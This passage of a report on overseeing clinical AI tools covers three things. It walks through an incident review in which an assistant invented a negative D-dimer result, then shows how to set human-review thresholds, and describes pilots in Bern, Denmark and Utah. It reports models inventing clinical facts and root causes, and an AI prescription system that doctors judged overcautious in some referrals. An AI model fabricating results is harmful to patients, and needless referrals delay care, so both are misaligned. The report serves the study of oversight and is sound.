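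The reviewers then add the line "D-dimer not done" to the notes and run the case another 20 times. None of these runs contains the false result. If the line had no effect and the seven errors fell at random among the 40 runs, all seven would be in the 20 runs without it only about once in 240 times. So the line very probably makes the error less frequent, which supports the explanation that the model fills a gap when the notes don't mention the test.

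The guideline may still have played a part. Its phrase "if D-dimer negative" may have introduced the idea of a negative result, and the new line may have outweighed it. The reviewers can test this by removing the phrase and keeping the original notes. They can also add an irrelevant line, such as "Hearing test not done", to check whether any extra text about missing tests would have had the same effect.

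Zero errors in 20 runs doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 runs would be

0.85^20 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. That is unlikely but possible, so a rate of around 15% is about the highest that fits the result. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of error-free runs, which gives 3/20, or 15%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the reviewers would need about 300 runs without an error. Even then, they would have tested only one patient's notes, and the model might behave differently with another's.

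The reviewers still don't know whether the false result caused the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the model rated an embolism unlikely in 9 of the 20 unchanged runs, including all 7 with the false result, and in 3 of the 20 runs with the added line. This is consistent with the false result causing the wrong diagnosis, but if the added line had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence that the added line prevents the false statement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents the wrong diagnosis. More runs would help, and a hospital that controls the model could also test the D-dimer sentence directly by deleting it from the trace and having the model continue from there.

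Replays can test the cause of an incident only if they run on the same model version. Suppose the vendor updated the model the day after the incident, and 20 unchanged replays on the new version produce no false result. The update may have fixed the fault or made it rarer, but reviewers can't tell from the replays what the old version did. If the false result did appear, the new version could have produced it for a different reason. The same problem arises if someone has edited the prompt or the guideline since the incident. If the old version is gone, reviewers can still check the claims and the timeline, but the finding should state that nobody could test the cause.

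### Search the log for similar cases

The replays concern one patient, so the reviewers also search the event log for other patients whose outputs report a D-dimer result that the laboratory does not have. Suppose 640 outputs from the past three months mention a result, and 18 have no match in the laboratory's records. Five of the 18 report genuine results from other hospitals. The other 13, about 2% of the 640, report false results, including the one in this case. For ten of the other 12 patients, a doctor had ordered the test or a scan anyway. The hospital contacts the remaining two.

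The 2% is much lower than the 35% from the replays because most of the 640 patients really had been tested. The reviewers should also search for other tests the model might invent, such as a pregnancy test before an X-ray, because the fault probably isn't specific to D-dimer.

A log search can also find a fault that nobody has reported. In the Bern intensive care pilot, which did not use a language model, Noori and colleagues found that the predicted risk of organ failure fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside couldn't see the pattern. As in the D-dimer case, missing information seems to have lowered the predicted risk when it should have made the prediction less certain.

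The Bern team used the same log to check a complaint from staff about frequent alarms just after admission. They found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and that the rate in that hour was similar for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

### Write the finding

The finding should keep what the reviewers confirmed apart from what they inferred. For the D-dimer case, it might read:

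The assistant reported a negative D-dimer test that nobody had done. Dr B relied on this result, which appeared under the heading "Results". The same model version repeated the error in 7 of 20 replays. It made the error in none of 20 replays in which the notes recorded that the test had not been done, although the true error rate in that case could still be as high as about 15%. Gaps in the notes probably contributed to the false result. The false result may have led the model to judge an embolism unlikely, but the replays do not show whether it did.

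This evidence supports two changes. The hospital could have its software list important tests as "not done" and take every displayed result directly from the laboratory system, as the Taiwanese developers did with vital signs. It should then repeat the replays and the log search to see whether the changes worked. Reminding doctors to check results would be cheaper, but it would not fix the gap in the notes or the misleading heading.

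### Can another model do the review?

These steps take many hours, so hospitals may want a language model to do some of the work. Wang and colleagues tested four models on root cause analysis, using 19 published incidents from an American reporting system for radiotherapy. They gave each model a description of the incident and asked for a sequence of events, a cause-and-effect diagram, the causes, and suggested actions. A national panel of experts had already analysed every incident. Five medical physicists compared the models' answers with the panel's, and two of them rated each answer without knowing which model had written it.

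| Model | Expert panel's causes that the model found | Model's causes that the physicists judged correct | Answers rated as containing a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 88% | 32% |
| Grok 3 | 72% | 82% | 29% |
| o3 | 69% | 77% | 61% |

The models found most of the causes the panel identified, and the differences in how many each found could be due to chance. Their hallucination rates differed more clearly. The researchers described most hallucinations as minor, typically explanatory details that the description didn't support, but they did not formally grade severity.

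The physicists accepted more of the models' causes than appeared in the panel's reports. About 70% of Gemini's causes matched the panel's analysis, while the physicists judged 92% correct. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to valid causes that the panel had left out, which probably explains part of it. But the physicists had only the written material and could not ask the clinic whether a suggested cause had really been present, so they may have accepted some causes that were plausible but had not occurred.

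One of the 19 cases was a routine alert, with no harm and no workflow failure. One model produced no root cause analysis, arguably the right response, but failed on every measure. The other three models wrote explanations that the case description did not support. A model told to find a root cause may well supply one even when there is none.

This is a serious risk when one model explains another's error. In the D-dimer incident, the laboratory never had a result, but a reviewing model given the incident report might write, plausibly, that the assistant had read an outdated one. If the reviewing model also reads the assistant's trace, it may accept the explanation there and repeat it more persuasively. The hospital would then have two fluent accounts that agree, with no independent evidence for either.

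Wang and colleagues propose using models only for a first draft and having specialists verify every cause and action. They point out that a real investigation includes examining the workflow, reviewing system logs and discussing the case, none of which the models did. The incidents were also public, so the expert analyses may have been in the models' training data. For AI incidents, a model could help by splitting a trace into claims or searching for similar outputs, because a person can check both against the log.

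The study did not test whether a reasoning trace helps human reviewers. A direct test would give two groups the same incidents and execution records, but give the traces to only one. The researchers would have to plant the causes themselves, for example by inserting another patient's letter into a prompt, so that they knew the correct answer for each incident. The traces may help reviewers find the false claim sooner, but may also distract them from a cause that isn't in the traces.

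### Who takes part, and what the vendor owes

The D-dimer review needs an emergency doctor who did not treat the man, someone who can read the logs, and a patient safety specialist to lead it. Dr B and the nurse should explain how they work and comment on the draft. The man should be able to take part if he wants to, because he may know something that isn't in the record.

The vendor has to be involved because it may hold the only copies of the prompt and the old model version. It also has a reason to blame Dr B's check, just as the hospital has a reason to blame the model, so the hospital should get the raw records and the output of every replay, not only the vendor's conclusions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, a proposal for dividing responsibility, argues that neither an internal review nor a court can determine the cause if nobody can reconstruct which version ran and what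 it produced. The hospital has much less bargaining power after an incident, and NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, slides from a nurses' insurance provider, advises buyers to negotiate for monitoring information before they sign.

Reviews can also take place without an incident. A resolution sent to the American Medical Association (AMA) in April 2026 proposed regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. This would reduce hindsight bias, because reviewers would also see the cases that went well. A busy hospital probably couldn't review every such patient, though, so a random sample would be more realistic.

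### Who is liable

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, set out its position on liability for clinical AI in October 2026. It argues that doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools each have distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It does not accept that doctors should be the barrier between AI and patient harm when so much of the development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

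Earlier that month, the AMA had published guidance on AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it recommends assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the D-dimer case, this would spread responsibility widely. The vendor controlled the model, and the hospital decided how the notes recorded missing tests. Dr B could have opened the laboratory results, but she may not have known that the assistant sometimes invented them.

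None of this is law, and the AMA represents doctors, who benefit if someone else is liable. In November it went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports a new policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the doctor, should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. This leaves open what counts as a defect. A model that invents a result in 35% of replays looks defective, but the vendor could argue that the hospital's notes were incomplete.

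One expert quoted by Medical Economics (2025) thinks American doctors probably carry the most legal risk for now. In the UK, Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, fears that doctors will become a "liability sink" for errors in systems they hardly control. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that strict product liability in England and Wales generally doesn't cover stand-alone software, so an injured patient would normally have to prove negligence.

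Patients may struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm, according to Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief. A well-documented replay test could help with all three. For example, the runs with "D-dimer not done" in the prompt are evidence that adding this line would have made the false result less likely. That evidence could also be used against the hospital or the vendor, so both have a reason not to run the test unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

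## How is a review threshold set, and when should an incident raise it?

Once reviewers have explained an error, the hospital has to decide whether people should check more of the tool's later outputs, for example by raising the review threshold. Extra checks take staff away from other work, so the hospital needs to know whether they would prevent enough harm to be worth the time. A single incident, however alarming, is often weak evidence about that.

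### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a review costs R and an error that nobody corrects costs L on average. An output is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who sees a wrong output corrects it with probability c, the catch rate. Checking the output then saves p × c × L on average, so it is worth doing if

p × c × L > R

Dividing both sides by c × L gives the break-even point, which is an error probability of R / (c × L). If the confidence score is calibrated, an output's probability of error is 1 minus its score. The hospital should therefore review every output that scores below

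1 − R / (c × L)

For example, suppose a review costs $5 (about four minutes of a doctor's time at $75 an hour), a missed error costs $500, and the catch rate is 0.7. The threshold is then 1 − 5/(0.7 × 500), or about 0.986, so any output with more than about a 1.4% chance of being wrong is worth checking. The next table gives the threshold for other values, with a review still costing $5.

| Catch rate | Missed error costs $50 | Missed error costs $500 | Missed error costs $5,000 |
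|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| 0.35 | 0.714 | 0.971 | 0.997 |

A lower catch rate lowers the threshold, because review is less useful when it finds fewer errors.

The cost of a missed error is the hardest number to estimate, since it has to cover everything from a misspelt address to a missed clot in the lung. Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of output, such as 0.857 for appointment letters and 0.999 for medication lists, makes this easier. A hospital can also use the formula to work out what error cost a threshold implies. With the same review cost and catch rate, a threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a missed error costs about $36 (5 / (0.7 × 0.2)). Managers who think that figure is far too low have a reason to raise the threshold without waiting for an incident.

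Besides taking staff time, review can cause harm that the formula leaves out. Reviewers sometimes change a correct output into a wrong one, and a patient may go without a drug while waiting for a doctor to approve it. If a hospital doesn't have enough staff for every check the formula justifies, it should start with the outputs where a check helps most.

### A worked example

In this constructed example, a tool produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 200 are wrong. The costs and catch rate are the same as before.

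| Confidence score | Outputs | Errors | Error rate | Cost of reviewing them all | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | $5,000 | $28,000 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,500 | 45 | 3% | $7,500 | $15,750 |
| Above 0.90 | 7,500 | 75 | 1% | $37,500 | $26,250 |

The hospital currently reviews outputs that score below 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would increase the number of errors reviewers see from 80 to 125. It would also add 1,500 four-minute checks, or 100 hours of work. Reviewers would correct 31 or 32 more errors, about one for every three extra hours. On these figures the change is worthwhile, because it saves about twice what it costs.

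Also reviewing the outputs with confidence scores above 0.90 would not be worthwhile, because it would cost $37,500 and save only $26,250. The 75 errors among those outputs, more than a third of all errors, would therefore still reach staff unchecked.

The scores in this example are not calibrated. If they were, outputs scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 would be wrong 10% to 20% of the time, not 3%. The tool is more reliable than its scores imply, so a hospital that applied the formula's 0.986 directly could review thousands of outputs that aren't worth checking. The hospital should instead set the threshold at the score where the error rate in its own audits falls below 1.4%.

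### What an incident can change

Suppose an output that scored 0.85 harms a patient. The hospital already expected 45 errors a month in that group, and one more would raise the error rate from 3.00% to 3.07%, which barely strengthens the case for reviewing the group. An incident justifies a new threshold only if it changes one of the estimates in the formula or shows that the scores are less reliable than the hospital thought.

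An incident might change the estimated cost of a missed error. The hospital may have assumed that a specialist would notice a false diagnosis before treatment began, and the incident may show that nobody did. If the estimate doubles to $1,000, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.7%. It then becomes worthwhile to review the outputs that score above 0.90, which are wrong 1% of the time.

An incident can also lower the estimated catch rate. Dr B saw the false D-dimer result and accepted it, so a higher threshold would only have sent the output to the same doctor. With a lower catch rate, the formula gives a lower threshold, which sounds perverse after a patient has been harmed. The better response is to make the check more effective, for example by displaying results directly from the laboratory system. The extra work from a higher threshold could also reduce the catch rate. If it fell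 below about 0.45, reviewers would correct fewer errors out of 125 than they previously did out of 80.

A single confident error doesn't show that the scores are miscalibrated, since outputs with a calibrated score of 0.93 are wrong 7% of the time. To test the scores, the hospital has to check many outputs. It could audit a random 300 of those scoring above 0.90, which would take 20 hours, and expect to find about three errors. If it found 12, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 7%, well above the break-even rate. The hospital should repeat this audit regularly, because staff who check only low-scoring outputs won't find out how often the high-scoring ones are wrong.

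The overall figures can also hide a group for which the scores are badly off. The New York pilot used a model, not a language model, to predict missed appointments. Noori and colleagues found that patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%. At other times of day, the model predicted too many missed appointments. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they hardly affected the overall figures. After an incident, a hospital should therefore audit outputs similar to the one that failed, such as those from the same clinic or about the same kind of document.

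### A targeted rule

If reviewers know what went wrong, they can often write a rule for that fault. After the D-dimer case, for example, the hospital could set its software to require human review of any output that cites a test result missing from the patient's record, whatever the output's score.

Suppose the rule flags 60 of the 10,000 outputs a month. Forty of them are wrong, and 25 of those score above 0.90.

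| Change | Extra review time | Extra errors reviewers see | Errors corrected at a catch rate of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 hours | 45 | 31 or 32 |
| Review outputs that cite an absent result | 4 hours | Up to 40 | Up to 28 |

The targeted rule catches nearly as many errors in a twenty-fifth of the time, and it sends to review confident errors that the higher threshold would miss. Reviewers would probably also catch a larger share of the errors they see, because they know which sentence to check. "Up to" appears in the table because some of the 40 errors may score below 0.80, and staff would already be reviewing those.

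But the rule finds only one kind of error. It would miss a dropped "no" or the wrong dose of a real drug. A hospital that adds a rule after every incident will also eventually have a long list that nobody maintains. A threshold gives some protection against errors nobody has thought of. It is the better choice when the review finds no clear cause, or when an audit finds a higher error rate across many kinds of output.

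### Learning when to defer

A threshold doesn't account for how skilled each reviewer is at each kind of case. Suppose a model is 85% likely to be right about a rare disease, and the doctor on duty is 70% likely to be. Sending her the case could make the answer worse, even though the model's score is fairly low. Learning-to-defer methods address this by training software to decide which cases to hand over. Ideally, the software learns from past cases that include both the AI's answer and the reviewer's, and hands over a case when the reviewer is more likely to be right.

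*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) reports that Mozannar and Sontag proved that some ways of training such a system lead to the best possible deferral policy. Such proofs generally assume that training data is plentiful and that future cases and reviewers resemble past ones, so they do not establish any particular error rate for a hospital with a few hundred labelled cases and a changing rota of doctors.

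Kondadadi and Ortega tested a simpler version in which the reviewer was another AI model. BioBERT, a small model trained on medical text, decided whether a sentence described a side effect of a drug. A second program used 18 features, including BioBERT's confidence, the length of the sentence and phrases such as "caused by", to estimate the chance that BioBERT was wrong. When that chance was high enough, GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose language model, made the decision instead.

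| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 |
| BioBERT alone | 0.911 |
| Fixed confidence threshold of 0.95 | 0.921 |
| Learned deferral | 0.928 |

The F1 score combines missed side effects and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5-nano was much worse overall than BioBERT but still improved the result, because it found 95% of the side effects while BioBERT found 88%. Learned deferral sent it only 7% of the sentences. The test used 500 sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that differences below 0.01 may not be significant. Learned deferral and the fixed threshold differed by 0.007, so the experiment doesn't establish that the more complicated method is better.

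A system that defers to people also needs a usable confidence score. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, had a language model read reports of spinal scans and judge whether the spine was narrowed at particular places. They obtained a probability in two ways, by asking the model to state one in its answer and by training a small classifier on the model's internal states. They measured the average gap between the predicted probability and how often narrowing was present.

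The gap was 0.27 for the stated probabilities and 0.01 for the classifier. About 95% of the examples had no narrowing, so the classifier's gap is small largely because most cases were easy. On a measure that gives more weight to the rarer predictions, the gaps were 0.23 and 0.08. A hospital should therefore be wary of a confidence score that a model simply writes down. The stated probabilities were still fairly good at ranking cases by certainty, so a hospital could use them to choose which outputs to check first, even if it can't put them into the formula. The classifier did better, but it needs the model's internal states, which most buyers of a finished tool can't see.

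Strong and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a threshold based on its workload and appetite for risk. Roy's *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (2026) proposes a broader system that would also hand over cases when it detected an unfamiliar context or an ethical concern, but nobody has yet tested this design on clinical cases.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a threshold that keeps a chosen kind of error below a limit. It needs no estimate of costs and works even if the scores are badly calibrated.

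Suppose a hospital wants at most 1% of outputs to be both wrong and unreviewed. It takes a random sample of n past outputs and has experts find all the errors in them. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors that would have skipped review, k. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01

With a sample of 1,000 outputs, k can be at most 9. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.80 would leave about 12 errors unreviewed and 0.90 would leave seven or eight, so the method would usually choose a threshold between the two. The extra 1 in the formula is a safety margin, which matters more when the sample is small.

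The guarantee is that the next output has at most a 1% chance of being both wrong and unreviewed, averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn. It assumes that new outputs come from the same mix as the sample, so an updated model or a new clinic can invalidate it. It is also an average over all patients, so the rate of unreviewed errors could be 0.5% for most of them and 5% for a small group. The calculation counts every error sent to a reviewer as caught, but with a catch rate of 0.7, reviewers would miss 30% of them.

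After an incident, a fresh random sample would show whether errors have become more common. Adding the failed output to the existing sample and recalculating would be a mistake, because the method relies on random selection and the hospital found that output through the harm it did.

### How three programmes changed their rules

Real changes of rule do not always mean more human checking. Of the four changes in this table, only the last increased it.

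| Programme | Change | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, Bern | Doctors no longer receive alarms from the first hour after admission | Reduced |
| Breast screening, Denmark | One radiologist reads scans with a risk score up to 7, instead of up to 5 | Reduced |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Doctors check every renewal at first, then a sample | To be reduced in stages |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Stricter rules for particular drugs | Increased |

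In Bern, the event log had confirmed the staff's complaint about frequent alarms just after admission. Doctors were usually already at the bedside in that hour, so the alarms distracted them and provided little information. Withholding these alarms was reasonable.

Changing the threshold is not a sensible fix for the other problem in the Bern log, falsely reassuring scores based on old laboratory results. In patients who were about to deteriorate, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their results aged. Noori and colleagues think the model had partly learned to treat recent tests as a sign that doctors were worried. The developers had tested for this before launch and found only a minor effect, but their test excluded times when key measurements were missing. The hospital would have to flag a large share of its patients to raise an alarm at a risk of 0.01. A targeted rule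 would work better, such as showing the risk as "unknown" when the results are too old.

Changing the alarms may also change the data the model receives. Doctors ordered a blood test for lactate, which can rise when circulation fails, within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same decline that set off the alarms. If the alarms did prompt tests, removing alarms could leave the model with older results.

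The Danish system scored each breast scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared screening in the Capital Region before and after the system's launch in November 2021. Before the launch, two radiologists read every scan. Afterwards, only one radiologist read scans that scored up to 5, and on 3 May 2022 the programme raised this cut-off to 7. Because the score measures risk, raising the cut-off meant less human checking.

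The programme used 33.5% fewer readings than it would have if every scan had been read twice. The share of women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the share with a false alarm fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These results are encouraging for the programme as a whole, but they combine the periods before and after the cut-off changed, so they can't show the effect of that change. The typical gap between screenings also grew from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers more time to develop and may explain part of the rise in detection. Some women had only about six months of follow-up, which is too short to find many of the cancers that screening missed.

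*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 past Norwegian screenings to estimate what would happen if no radiologist read the low-risk scans, which gives a better idea of what moving the cut-off from 5 to 7 involves.

| Scans left unread | Fall in reading volume | Detected cancers among the unread scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) |
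| Scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |

Moving the cut-off would have removed 15,297 more scans from the radiologists' workload and missed six more cancers, or about one for every 2,550 scans removed. By the rule derived earlier, radiologists should read these scans if the harm of missing a cancer is more than about 2,550 times the burden of reading a scan. The Danish change was less risky because one radiologist still read every scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* summarises a study by Balta and colleagues, which found that having only one radiologist read scans scored from 1 to 7 would have missed none of the cancers that screening detected.

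### Utah's AI prescription renewals

The Utah pilot is the closest of these cases to a language-model tool in ordinary care. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses generative AI to question patients and renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

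- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In every phase, the system must refer to a doctor any case it flags as unclear or risky, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor themselves.

The phases depend on the number of patients. The agreement names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Even if doctors found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (3/250). The first 250 patients may also include very few who take the riskier drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each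 class of drugs. That would partly solve the problem, but the signed agreement doesn't require it.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was in its first phase, so a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer at the time, but it does not cover the later phases, when most renewals would reach patients without a doctor's approval. News From The States reported that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, but without pass marks it is unclear what would count as a miss.

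The results from the first five months appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| The AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as a laboratory result) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI was too cautious) |

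The 65 renewals matter more because a doctor can stop them in the first phase, but in the second they would reach the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. Not all of them would have been mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

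In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed stricter rules for some of the drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent clots, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The system would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids on its own. Slides from the State of Utah later listed changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug and a clearer process for others.

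These rules are targeted because they apply however confident the AI is. The memorandum attributes them to concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised publicly. As of the status page, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident. The memorandum also considers allowing renewals only if Doctronic could obtain the patient's medical record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It recommends encouraging these steps but not requiring them, partly because adults without a regular primary care provider, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate, could lose access to the service. In the formula, that lost access is part of the cost of a review.

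No public document shows a hospital or company raising a confidence threshold because of any of the language-model errors described so far. Utah increased checking for a language-model tool in response to experts' concerns rather than an error. Bern and Denmark changed their rules for other kinds of AI, but both reduced checking. Hospitals may well raise thresholds after incidents without disclosing it, but for now the case for doing so rests on arguments like the one above, with no documented example to test them against.

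### Who approves a change

A threshold is easy to change, often by editing one number in a settings file, so a hospital needs a rule about who may do it. In Utah, Doctronic can't change the pilot's safety procedures unless the director of the state's AI office approves the amendment in writing, after consulting the licensing division. This helps protect against what Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor quoted by TechTarget, calls "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to a tool after its adoption with much less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

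For software that is legally a medical device in the United States, the FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might let the manufacturer set the review threshold anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95, provided that tests on recent cases show no rise in unreviewed errors. Removing human review would fall outside such a plan and would probably need a new application.

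These plans do not cover scribes and other software that isn't legally a device, and a hospital doesn't need one to check more outputs than the manufacturer requires. A hospital can still borrow the idea by writing down in advance what evidence would justify raising or lowering the threshold, so that nobody has to invent a standard right after an incident.

Before approving a change, the hospital can test the new threshold on last month's event log to see how many more outputs staff would have had to check and how many known errors those outputs included. The hospital should then record the old and new values, the reason for the change, who approved it and when they will look at it again. It also has to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, because the new version may give the same outputs higher scores, and fewer would then go to review at the same threshold.

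### When the threshold can come down again

After a serious incident with an unknown cause, a hospital may reasonably check everything for a while, because it no longer has a reliable estimate of the error rate. In the worked example, this would take 667 hours a month, compared with 67 hours at a threshold of 0.80. Few hospitals could keep checking everything, so an emergency rule that requires it needs an end date.

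Before lowering the threshold, the hospital needs evidence that the outputs it would stop checking have an error rate below the break-even point of 1.4%. A month with few reported errors is not enough, since errors often go unreported. The extra reviews can provide some of the evidence. Suppose the hospital has raised the threshold to 0.90 and the vendor has fixed a fault, and reviewers then find five errors in a month among the 1,500 outputs that score between 0.80 and 0.90. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the true number is about seven, or 0.5%. Allowing for chance, the rate is unlikely to be above 1.1%, so the hospital could return the threshold to 0.80.

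That calculation depends on the catch rate. If reviewers had caught only 30% of the errors, the five they found would imply about 17 in total, and the error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. An independent audit of a random sample from the same group would avoid this problem, because auditors can spend longer on each output than busy staff can.

Utah will face a similar decision if its pilot moves beyond the first phase. The state's AI office has welcomed the system's caution for now but would like to reduce it eventually without compromising safety, because unnecessary referrals delay treatment. The 87 overcautious referrals in every 1,000 requests are a reason to relax the rules on when the AI must consult a doctor, but the 65 renewals that doctors questioned suggest that review of its approvals should stay as strict as it is. The state could, for example, let the AI handle more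 of the simple cases while a doctor still checks each renewal before it goes out.

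## Do reviewers catch the errors that are sent to them?

The threshold calculations so far assumed that reviewers correct 70% of the wrong outputs they see. In experiments, doctors have often accepted wrong advice from an AI, even after training in how to use it, so the real catch rate may be much lower.

### The break-even catch rate

In the worked example, reviewers correct 56 of the 80 errors they see at a threshold of 0.80. Raising it to 0.90 increases their monthly checks from 1,000 to 2,500 and the errors among them to 125. If the hospital adds no staff, the time for each check falls from 4 minutes to 1.6, and reviewers will probably catch a smaller share. They correct more errors than before only if the catch rate stays above

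56/125 ≈ 0.45

If the hospital pays for the 100 extra hours instead, reviewers can still spend four minutes on each output. The extra hours cost $7,500, as much as 15 missed errors at $500 each. For the change to justify that cost, reviewers would have to correct at least 71 errors, a catch rate of about 57%.

| Catch rate at a threshold of 0.90 | Errors corrected | Change from a threshold of 0.80 |
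|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87 or 88 | 31 or 32 more |
| 57% | About 71 | 15 more |
| 45% | About 56 | None |
| 34% | About 42 | 14 fewer |

Even with extra staff, the catch rate could still fall at the higher threshold, because it is harder for reviewers to stay alert when errors are rarer. They see 19 correct outputs for each wrong one, compared with about 11 or 12 at the lower threshold.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

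Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among users of clinical software. Language models plausibly make the problem worse, according to the review, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

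Anchoring is a related problem, in which the first answer a person sees influences how she interprets everything after it. A doctor who reads "probably a clot in the lung" before she meets the patient may pay more attention to breathlessness than to fever. She may check the case carefully and still reach the wrong diagnosis, so a reminder to check would not help much.

People may also rely on a tool more as it gets better. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, describes an experiment in which laypeople used an AI to predict the outcomes of speed dates. They agreed with it about 75% of the time when researchers told them it was 60% accurate, and about 82% of the time when the stated accuracy was 95%. Tajima estimates the resulting errors by multiplying people's reliance on the AI by its error rate:

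- 60% accurate: 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30
- 95% accurate: 0.82 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

In this simple model, people accept a larger share of the better tool's mistakes but still make far fewer errors with it. The model assumes that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. Results from speed dating are also a poor guide to medicine.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, that did not use a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 breast scans alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

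| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. The figures may not apply in a hospital, where a tool would normally be wrong less often than 12 times in 40 and radiologists would have more time to learn its weaknesses.

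A trial with a language model also found that wrong advice did harm. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one randomly chosen group, while the other group's suggestions had none.

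The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports an average of 84.9% with correct advice and about 14 points lower with flawed advice. If the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were unaffected, the drop among those who did would have been about 20 points (14/0.7).

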